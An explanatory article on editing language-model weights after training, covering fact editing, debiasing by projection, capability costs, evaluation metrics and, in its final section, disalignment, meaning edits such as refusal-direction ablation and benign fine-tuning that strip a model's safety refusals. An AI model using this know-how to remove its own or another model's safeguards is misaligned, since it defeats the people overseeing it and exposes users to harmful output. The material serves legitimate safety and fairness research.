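# Editing a language model's weights to remove safety alignment, strengthen it, or remove bias

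## What it means to edit a model after training

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Post-hoc model editing changes the model's behaviour by directly altering some of those weights after training has ended, with little or no new training. Researchers first used it to correct single facts. Later they turned to whole behaviours, including three that bear on safety and fairness: making a model stop refusing harmful requests (disalignment), making it refuse them more reliably (alignment enhancement), and stopping it from preferring stereotyped statements about social groups (bias removal). Editing requires access to the weights, so researchers rely mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

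### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both parts mostly multiply vectors by matrices, and the entries of those matrices are the model's weights. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each request using the same weights.

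A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. For one token, in symbols,

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the stream after layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ is what attention adds there and m⁽ˡ⁾ is what the MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have written. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues worked out their analysis on toy models with no MLPs and at most two layers, but the additive structure belongs to the architecture and holds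 at any size.

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change to one matrix can affect every layer after it. This helps explain how a small edit can shift a whole behaviour, and how it can do damage far from its target. Many concepts also seem to correspond to a direction in the stream, a vector along which the activations vary as the concept is more or less present. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that this is only an approximation, with known exceptions such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

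### How a model comes to refuse

*Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists the stages of training as pretraining, instruction tuning, preference alignment and sometimes fine-tuning for a particular task. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it to do so, using examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment then uses judgements about which responses are better to make the preferred kind more probable. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

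Safety alignment is the training that makes a model decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Content moderation instead uses a separate program or set of rules to check the model's inputs and outputs, and it can be switched off without changing the model. The effects of safety alignment are stored in the same matrices as grammar, arithmetic and geography, so editing those matrices can change them, but it is hard to do so without affecting other abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places editing after alignment and fine-tuning, and describes it as an efficient way to update a model's knowledge or parameters.

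### Where editing begins and ends

Post-hoc editing directly alters selected weights of a trained model, with little or no further training. Some researchers use "editing" more broadly. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to any intervention after pretraining, which would include safety alignment itself. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that add new parameters without changing the existing ones. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates editing from four related techniques that may have the same aim.

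Prompting changes only the input, so an instruction affects a model's answers only while it is in the prompt. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They depend on particular wordings and leave the model itself unchanged, so a successful jailbreak is not disalignment.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The basic form described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds a fixed vector s, multiplied by a strength λ, to the output of one layer at every step of generation, so an activation a becomes a + λs. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) applies this to social bias. On one test question, Mistral 7B Instruct chose a named person, David Li, without the steering vector and "Can't answer" with it. Steering here has the same aim as editing weights to remove bias, but the weights never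 change, so the old answer returns when the vector is removed.

Full fine-tuning changes a model's weights, potentially all of them, in many small steps that reduce its error on a set of examples. Nobody chooses in advance which weights should change or by how much. Training an adapter is a similar process that takes fewer computing resources. In low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, the original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen while training adjusts two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W₀.

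Two hard cases test the definition, and the easier one is a steering vector built permanently into the weights. Whether anyone can do this depends on the kind of steering. An offset adds the same vector whatever the input. A projection instead removes from each activation its component along a chosen direction. Projection is a linear operation, and so is the multiplication by which a layer writes to the stream, so one altered matrix can do the work of both at no extra cost. As Glass and colleagues explain, a weight matrix cannot absorb a constant offset in this way, because its output depends on its input. (A layer with a bias term, here a stored constant that it adds to every output, could hold one, but some models have no such terms.)

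A change to a model counts as an edit once it is in the weights. Nobody has to intervene while the model runs, and anyone who copies the weights file copies the behaviour. Glass and colleagues tested this with a harmless target, short answers, in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They strengthened a direction associated with brevity, and the mean answer to prompts asking for a very brief summary fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the mean was 68.6 tokens, but three models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, while two went most or all of the way back to their original length. Across all their experiments, which also covered refusal, later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the weight change. An edit can therefore remain in the weights, and still count as an edit, after the behaviour it produced has faded.

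It is harder to say whether merging an adapter counts as editing a model after training. One can add the adapter's update BA to the original weights W₀ once, then store only the sum, W = W₀ + BA. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes this step in current practice and notes that the merged model runs no slower than the original. The merged file's format does not record whether BA came from training or a calculation. A rank-one adapter also closely resembles a steering vector, the other hard case. Its update BA is a single column b times a single row aᵀ, so for an input z it adds (aᵀz)b to the layer's output. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore treats a rank-one adapter as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

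Whether a change counts as an edit therefore depends on its origin, not its form. A merged adapter from an ordinary training run is fine-tuning stored in compact form, but the same change would be an edit if someone had worked it out and written it into the matrix. The distinction is not sharp, because some editing methods run a short optimisation to find the vector they will write, and others start from a second model that somebody has already fine-tuned. The phrase "little or no further training" covers both. Drawing the line elsewhere would not change any experimental result.

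### From single facts to whole behaviours

The best-known early edits concerned facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores them. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the activations for the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored single activations to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, they found a strong concentration of influence in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

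Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one MLP matrix in that region as a store of paired vectors. A key k stands for a subject, and multiplying the matrix by k returns a value v, which carries what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key k* for the Space Needle, finds by optimisation a value v* that leads the model to answer "Paris", and replaces the matrix W with

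Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the difference between v* and W's current output for k*. The added term is one column times one row, so the edit is rank-one. The new matrix maps k* exactly to v* and changes the values for the other stored keys as little as possible in the least-squares sense.

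The ROME paper tests each edit on rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects as well as the original prompt, because a model that only repeats a new sentence has not learned a new fact. When the edits inserted deliberately false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it still favoured the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning a single layer also achieved 100% on the original prompt, but only 40.4% for neighbouring subjects. ROME writes only one fact at a time, in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

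The method's successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spread the change over six layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted 10,000 facts. The edited model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, reduced that accuracy to 0.9%. Damage can still accumulate when MEMIT is used repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily when MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, with a pool of 2,000 facts.

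Task vectors extended model editing beyond facts. Ilharco and colleagues computed a task vector by subtracting a pretrained model's weights from the weights of the same model after fine-tuning on a task (τ = θ_ft − θ_pre). Anyone can add this vector, at a chosen strength, to a model of the same architecture to give it the ability to do the task, or subtract the vector to remove that ability. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Toxicity can appear in answers on any subject, so it could not have been stored as a single pair.

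Later work used both routes to edit behavior rather than facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other fact-editing methods to moral judgements about actions. The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* cites edits that target toxic answers, social bias, private data and personality traits. It describes the detoxification work as promising, with a slight loss of general ability.

### Adding a function, deleting a function

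*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) makes explicit the objective that ROME and MEMIT share, which is to store the new association and preserve the old ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT looks for the closest overall fit, which allows it to write many associations at once. *CNT* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) sets a similar pair of goals for whole behaviours. It calls such a behaviour a function, meaning something that a set of weights enables a model to do on a particular kind of task. Function addition gives a model a behaviour it lacks, and function deletion suppresses one it has.

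Write F for the original model, F′ for the edited one, F* for a model that behaves as desired, and g for the function in question. A successful edit satisfies

Δ_g(F′, F*) ≤ ε and Δ_¬g(F′, F) ≤ δ.

The left-hand condition, the target condition, requires the edited model to come within ε of the desired behaviour on requests involving g. The right-hand one, the preservation condition, requires it to stay within δ of the original model's behaviour on all other requests. Zhao and colleagues use a real model as F*, a donor that already has the function and supplies weights to the model being repaired, but any clear standard of the desired behaviour could serve as F*.

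Suppose a model answers "How long should I boil an egg?" with four paragraphs, and its owner wants two sentences. The edit meets the target condition if the new answer is about two sentences long, where ε is the number of extra words the owner will accept. It meets the preservation condition if the cooking time is still right and the model translates, calculates and declines harmful requests much as it did before. An edit must meet both conditions, because a model that replied "Six minutes" to every question would be brief but useless, while one that still gave the four accurate paragraphs would be unchanged.

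Measuring only the behavior an edit targets can favor a method that ruins the model. Besides subtracting a task vector, Ilharco and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting toxic text. Gradient ascent cut toxic outputs to 0.0%, lower than subtracting the task vector did. But it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to more than 10¹⁰, and the model could no longer write. Subtracting the task vector raised perplexity only to 16.9.

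ε and δ have no natural values. Wu and colleagues define model editing so that outputs outside the scope of the edit must not change at all, which amounts to δ = 0. That is a sensible ideal, but edits to shared matrices rarely attain it, and even ROME's single-fact edits lower scores on neighbouring subjects by a few points. Deciding what falls within the scope also takes judgement. A reworded question about eggs plainly falls under g, but a request for a full recipe may or may not. No one can check all of a model's other behaviour, so a reported δ covers only the tasks that somebody chose to test.

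### Where the three uses fall

Disalignment is function deletion because the edit suppresses the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. For the person making the edit, preservation means that the model keeps its knowledge and fluency. Alignment enhancement is function addition because it supplies refusal that is missing or too weak. Preservation must then also include answering harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would still meet the target condition of refusing harmful requests.

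Bias removal can count as either an addition or a deletion. Zhao and colleagues present it as an addition, in which they transfer the function of producing unbiased content from a fairer model to a biased one. But one could equally say that the same change in the weights deletes a preference for stereotyped statements. Both descriptions are possible because g is only a name for a pattern of requests and responses, and the absence of many such patterns also has a name. The owner of the egg-boiling model could claim to have added brevity or deleted long-windedness, and disalignment could be described as adding unconditional compliance. The mechanics may not settle the question either, since in cross-model neuron transfer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, both kinds of edit overwrite some of one model's weights with another's.

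The edits still differ in where their material comes from. An editor can often suppress a behaviour using what the model already contains, but a behaviour the model lacks entirely has to come from somewhere else. Glass and colleagues note that strengthening a direction scales up a component that is already present and cannot create a new one. By that standard, enhancing a model whose refusals are unreliable may be more amplification than addition, and whether bias removal counts as addition depends on whether the model could already give an even-handed answer. Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that knowledge editing in general can revise what a model holds but is poorly suited to adding functions from outside. ROME's Paris edit doesn't quite fit this claim, since it adds an association that training never supplied, though a single false fact is very different from a behaviour.

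Whether an edit is labeled an addition or a deletion also affects the reported results. Zhao and colleagues average the results for additions and deletions separately, so moving bias removal from one group to the other would change both averages without changing any of the models.

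## How an edit costs capability, and how the cost is measured

Few edits fully meet the preservation condition, because the weights that produce one behaviour also affect others, and the directions along which a model represents different concepts often overlap. The loss of capability also depends on how many weights the edit changes, how strongly it changes them, and how many edits came before it. The loss that a study reports depends on what the researchers measured.

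### Weights that serve several functions

Deleting weights can reduce a model's general capability more than overwriting them does. Zhao and colleagues identified the roughly 0.2% of weights in Llama 3 8B most responsible for its refusals, then compared deleting them with overwriting them with a donor's values. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the unedited model scored about 68.3, the overwritten model 68.1, and the model with deleted weights 62.9. The deletion was meant to stop the refusals, but the model still refused every harmful request in the test. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single weight often contributes to several functions, so deleting it removes its part in all of them, while a compatible replacement can preserve most of them. The comparison fits that explanation but does not rule out others.

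Choosing weights by how active they are has the same problem. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited small models to make them less likely to obey instructions to lie. Their method scores each weight by its magnitude and by how much more active its input is under an instruction to lie than under a matching instruction to tell the truth. When they used the activity under only one of the two instructions, the edited model's perplexity at least doubled, presumably because many weights that are active during a lie are also active during everything else.

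The same holds for larger parts of a model. An attention head, one of the parallel attention units in a layer, may respond strongly to gendered pronouns and also help the model track whom a pronoun refers to. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) points out that setting the whole head's output to zero removes both functions. The paper's method instead subtracts only the part of the output that lies in a four-dimensional bias subspace.

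### Projection and overlapping directions

Subtraction of this kind can go into the weights. Let W be a matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream, and let v be a vector of length 1 along which gender varies. The edit is

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. For any input z, the new output is W′z = Wz − v(vᵀWz), which is the old output minus its component along v. After the edit, this matrix cannot write anything along the gender direction. Other layers still can, and what they have already written stays in the stream, so debiasing methods often project several layers.

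In two dimensions, with v = (1, 0), the projection sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. If another task relies on the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves (0, 0.8), which has 64% of the original squared length. If the task relies on (0.1, 0.995) instead, the vector keeps 99%. In general, a vector whose cosine with v is c keeps 1 − c² of its squared length. This fraction doesn't measure how much ability the model keeps, because later layers may work well with a weaker signal or may need the part that was removed.

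Directions in a real model overlap little by chance. The residual stream of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and two directions picked at random in that space have an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so removing one direction would barely affect an unrelated task. Directions for related concepts can overlap more, because training text links the concepts. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a program that screens job applications. Some professions are strongly associated with one gender, so removing gender from the program's representations can make it worse at recognising professions.

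Stereotyped and factual gender overlap, so an edit that removes the first can also weaken the second. After "The salesperson laughed because", a fair model should favour neither "he" nor "she", but after "The king laughed because" it should favour "he". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" and used regression to estimate how much stereotyped and factual gender each affected the difference. Their edit, DAMA, projects a 256-dimensional subspace out of nine layers of LLaMA 7B. It reduced the stereotype coefficient from 0.235 to −0.005, very close to the goal of zero. But the factual coefficient also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038, so a word such as "king" had hardly any influence on the pronoun.

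The same researchers later tried to preserve factual gender information. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, DAMA cut the factual coefficient from 0.333 to 0.090, while the new version left it at 0.209. The new version also removed less of the stereotype, leaving a coefficient of 0.140 compared with DAMA's 0.069. In the edited layers of Llama 2 13B, the new version erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotyped gender, but also removed 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

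A different kind of projection can protect a chosen task completely. Holstege and colleagues look for a matrix P that satisfies

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations x and the unwanted concept z, and Σ_xy is their covariance with the label y of the task. Under the left-hand condition no linear classifier can recover the concept. Under the right-hand one the task keeps its covariance in full. In the two-dimensional example, leaving aside a rescaling step in their method, P must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (0.6, 0.8) where it is. The matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1) does this. Other vectors bear the cost: (0, 1), which the ordinary projection would not have changed, becomes (0.75, 1). If the protected vector were (0.995, 0.1), almost parallel to v, the same construction would turn (0, 1) into (9.95, 1).

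Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that remove the same subspace lead to identical predictions if someone then refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). But the later layers of an edited language model are not refitted. They apply their old weights to altered vectors, so a projection that disturbs those vectors less should do less harm. Holstege and colleagues tested this by projecting a model's internal representations, not its weights.

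Removing one direction can still affect another that is perpendicular to it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing refusal directions perpendicular to the main one still greatly changed how far the models' activations lay along the main one. Later layers recombine the outputs of earlier layers nonlinearly, so two directions can be independent at one layer and interact at a later one. The c² calculation therefore gives the immediate loss from an edit, and the eventual loss may be larger or smaller.

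### Size, strength and repetition

An edit that removes more directions also removes more unrelated information. Taking 256 dimensions out of 4,096 removes, on average, 6.25% of the squared length of a random vector in each edited layer's output. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that widening the projection or extending it to more layers reduced bias further but raised perplexity, except that including the last two layers worsened both bias and perplexity. In later work, they suggest that editing too many layers may explain why Llama 3 8B lost more capability than the other models. With DAMA, its accuracy on one part of a school-science test fell from 67.1% to 64.6%.

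Removing extra directions can also bring diminishing gains. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove* (2026) examines word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language programs assigned to words. Most direct gender bias lay along a single leading component, but subtler associations were spread over many. Removing each additional component further distorted the embeddings' geometry.

Strength can vary while the set of edited weights stays the same. Subtracting only half of the component along v turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.3, 0.8), which keeps 73% of its squared length instead of 64%, but half of the gender signal also remains. The edit that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use has a similar setting:

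W′ = W ⊙ (1 + αM).

M marks the highest-scoring 4% of the entries in each matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At α = −0.5 the edit halves the marked weights, at −1 it sets them to zero, and below −1 it reverses their signs. The researchers chose the most effective setting that kept perplexity under 1.15 times its original value.

A separate edit to counter instructions to write sexist answers reduced the share of sexist answers in five models from 57.9% to 24.3% on average. Perplexity rose to between 1.04 and 1.14 times its original value, and MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Any method can look effective if its strength is not limited, so a fair comparison allows each method the same loss of capability. Under the same perplexity limit, Llama 3.1 8B gave non-sexist answers to 82.5% of the validation requests with the edit and 12.5% with activation steering.

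The effects of repeated edits are best known from work on editing facts. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the damage from successive ROME edits to noise, which moves the edited matrix away from its original state. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports the steepest fall in capability. After 100 successive edits with either AnyEdit or RECT, two older methods, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had near-zero accuracy at judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrase. Guessing would score about half on these tasks, which have two possible answers, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers.

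*FisherEdit* (2026) reports less damage from RECT than *ManiEdit* does. Scores on coding and advanced science tests still dropped noticeably, and perplexity rose over 1,000 edits. The difference may come from the material used, since the perplexity test used single facts and *ManiEdit* used longer free text.

Writing many facts at once also damages a model. According to *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, substantially impaired mathematics, sentiment classification and inference when they wrote thousands of facts simultaneously. *EAMET* (2025) reports that after MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into Qwen2.5 7B, scores on six language-understanding tasks differed from the unedited model's by 0.266 on average. When MEMIT's inventors inserted the same number of facts into GPT-J, accuracy on unrelated facts fell by less than half a point. The two studies used different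 models and different tests, and a model can keep its other facts while losing the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

All five papers introduce a new method that does better than the older ones, so there is reason for some caution about how badly the older ones appear to do. The results also apply only indirectly to edits of behaviour, because these usually involve a single intervention. They would matter more if someone edited one model to remove gender bias, then racial bias, then religious bias.

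### Measuring safety

The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Zhao and colleagues count refusals by searching each response for set phrases such as "I can't" or "As an AI". This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but it ignores the rest of the response. An answer that opened with "I can't wait to help" would count as a refusal, and a string of nonsense would count as compliance. If researchers instead count harmful content, the same nonsense counts as safe. This is a problem when evaluating the editing method Model Surgery, because models edited with it gave garbled or irrelevant answers to more than 40% of harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

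The harmful-response rate is the percentage of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful response, usually as judged by a second model trained to recognise such content. HarmBench, a standard test, also checks whether the response is relevant to the request. An edit that leaves a lower refusal rate can still score lower on HarmBench. One version of a disalignment edit to Mistral Nemo left a refusal rate of 1.0% and scored 92.7% on HarmBench, while a second version left a refusal rate of 0.3% but scored only 78.0%. Zhao and colleagues' examples of the second version's answers include repetitive text.

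None of these measures establishes competence. A high harmful-response rate shows that a model answers harmful requests, but not whether the answers would work. A response can be fluent, relevant and plainly harmful in intent but wrong in its details, which a general classifier can't reliably check.

A judge with more than two categories avoids some of the confusion. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had a model sort responses into sexist answers, fair answers, refusals and broken output, so that broken output would not be counted as fair. They checked the judge against human raters using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the raters, and 0.67 among the raters themselves. The judge was about as consistent as a person, but people disagreed fairly often about what counted as sexist.

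Compliance with benign requests is the percentage of harmless requests that a model answers, and a drop in it is called over-refusal. This measure matters most when an edit strengthens refusal, for example by injecting a refusal direction as a rank-one change. Obviously harmless questions reveal little, so tests such as XSTest use harmless requests designed to provoke mistaken refusals, such as how to kill a computer process. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* plots results on XSTest against safety on harmful requests at several steering strengths, which shows whether gains in safety come with more over-refusal.

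Some studies combine results on harmful and benign requests into one figure. Zhao and colleagues define refusal accuracy as the share of 300 harmful and 300 benign requests that a model handles correctly. A model scores 50% whether it refuses everything or nothing. Separate refusal rates for the two kinds of request are more informative, because a score of 80% could mean that the model refuses every harmful request and 40% of the benign ones, or that it answers every benign request and 40% of the harmful ones.

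Even a separate count of refusals on benign requests can miss a loss of capability. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested an edit against lying that reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction, by 8 to 29 points in four models. The models mostly corrected the facts instead of refusing, so a search for phrases like "I can't" would have missed most of these failures.

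### Measuring general capability

MMLU contains 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and the social sciences. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The large number of questions makes the score fairly precise. For a model that scores around 68%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a rise or fall of 0.2 points means little. But the model only has to pick a letter, so a stable score shows that it still recognises correct answers and gives no evidence that it can write a coherent page or a twenty-step argument.

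In open question answering, the model must produce the answer itself. The usual test is NQ-Open, which asks factual questions with short answers. Damage from an edit can lower NQ-Open scores more than MMLU scores. Zhao and colleagues compared deleting and overwriting the same weights in Llama 3 8B. With deletion, the MMLU score was 8% lower than with overwriting, and the NQ-Open score was 26% lower (22.63 compared with 30.55). Because its answers are only a few words long, NQ-Open tests recall better than reasoning.

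Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The figure covers every token of a long text and needs no answer key, but it is comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. The model also always sees the correct preceding words, so perplexity does not show what happens when it writes at length and has to build on its own mistakes.

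Limisiewicz and colleagues measured perplexity and test accuracy before and after applying DAMA to LLaMA models of four sizes:

| Model | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.1 → 28.9 | 30.3 → 30.8 | 69.1 → 68.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.8 → 21.0 | 43.3 → 43.5 | 70.6 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 20.5 → 19.6 | 55.7 → 56.1 | 72.9 → 71.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 19.5 → 20.1 | not measured | 73.9 → 67.7 |

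The smallest model had the largest rise in perplexity, 11%, but lost less than one point on ARC-Easy, a set of school-science questions. The largest model's perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost more than six points. Ranking the models by perplexity alone would therefore have given the wrong order for damage on science questions. The smallest model's steady MMLU score is also weak evidence, because at 30% it was already close to guessing and could not fall much further. The results for the 13B and 30B models are more reassuring.

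KL divergence compares the edited model directly with the original. At a given point in a text, let P(w) be the original model's probability that the next token is w, and Q(w) the edited model's. Then

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)).

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the original model gave two words a probability of 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). Researchers average it over many positions. On requests outside the edit's scope, this average comes close to the δ of the preservation condition, and it can reveal changes that leave every test answer the same. But it doesn't measure whether the edited model is better or worse, so a model that had improved at arithmetic would show a divergence too. A low average can also hide one altered word, such as a missing "not", that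 reverses a sentence's meaning.

### Measuring bias

The three standard measures come from StereoSet, a collection of test items with three possible completions each. An invented item might begin "My neighbour is a librarian", and offer "She likes silence" as the stereotyped completion, "She races motorbikes" as the anti-stereotyped one and "The kettle is blue" as the unrelated one. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, define the measures as follows. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage on which it gives at least one of those two a higher probability than the unrelated completion. The idealized CAT score (ICAT) combines them:

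ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 such items. It prefers a related completion on 180 of them and the stereotyped completion on 120. Its LMS is 90, its SS is 60, and its ICAT is 90 × 40/50 = 72. One edit brings SS to the ideal 50 but reduces LMS to 70, so ICAT falls to 70, reflecting the damage. Another edit brings SS to 55 and LMS to 80. ICAT is then 80 × 45/50, which is again 72, even though the model has become less biased and less coherent.

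Published results show the same weakness in ICAT. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared DAMA with fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on LLaMA 7B. The fine-tuned model had the better ICAT, 66.0 compared with 58.5, because its SS was closer to 50. But it had a lower LMS, 89.0 compared with 95.5, and its perplexity was 51.1, nearly double the unedited model's 26.1. The unedited model, a working language model, scored only 53.7 on ICAT, where random choice would score 50. Reports of ICAT should therefore include SS and LMS, along with a separate test of capability.

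SS records only which completion the model gives the higher probability, so a preference of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of 99 to 1. A model with strong stereotyped preferences on half the items and equally strong opposite preferences on the rest would score a perfect 50. SS also depends on the kind of sentence tested. DAMA removed almost all influence of stereotypes on pronouns after sentences about professions, but LLaMA 7B's SS for gender fell only from 71.9 to 69.3.

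Chand and colleagues also acknowledge criticism of the items themselves, including their spelling and grammar, their use of stereotypes specific to modern English-speaking cultures, and the possibility that some do not reflect a harmful bias at all. Reducing one bias can worsen another, so a good score in one category does not imply a good score in the others. The version that Chand and colleagues used had 976 items on race and only 78 on religion, so changing a model's preference on four religion items can move its religion score by five points.

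## Removing safety alignment

Disalignment is a lasting change to a model's weights that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The change must affect harmful requests in general, so a model altered to answer a single forbidden question is not disaligned. A change counts as disalignment whether or not anyone intended it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it answered rose to 53% after ten examples and 94% after a hundred.

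How often an edited model still refuses depends on the test conditions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) edited the same Llama model and tested it on HarmBench. It gave harmful answers to 22.6% of the requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and to 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B the figures were close, at 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. Any claim that a model is disaligned therefore needs a refusal rate and a description of how the researchers measured it.

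### Refusal, recognition and knowledge

The definition of disalignment covers only the removal of refusals. Disalignment might also remove a model's ability to recognize harmful requests or the knowledge needed to answer them usefully, so a model that has stopped refusing may or may not have either.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated whether recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are the same thing inside a model. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who developed cross-model neuron transfer.) They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The model has read the whole request by either point. Most requests can't show whether activations reflect harmfulness or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer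 harmless ones. The model's mistakes can, such as when it refuses a harmless request to explain how to kill the lights in a room.

At the end of each request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. So when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, its activations may still represent that request as harmless.

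To test the causal effect of each direction, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Adding the refusal direction to the activations generally left the answer at "No", while adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly". This difference suggests that the two directions carry different information. In Llama 2 their average cosine was only about 0.1, so erasing one would immediately remove only about 1% of the other's squared length.

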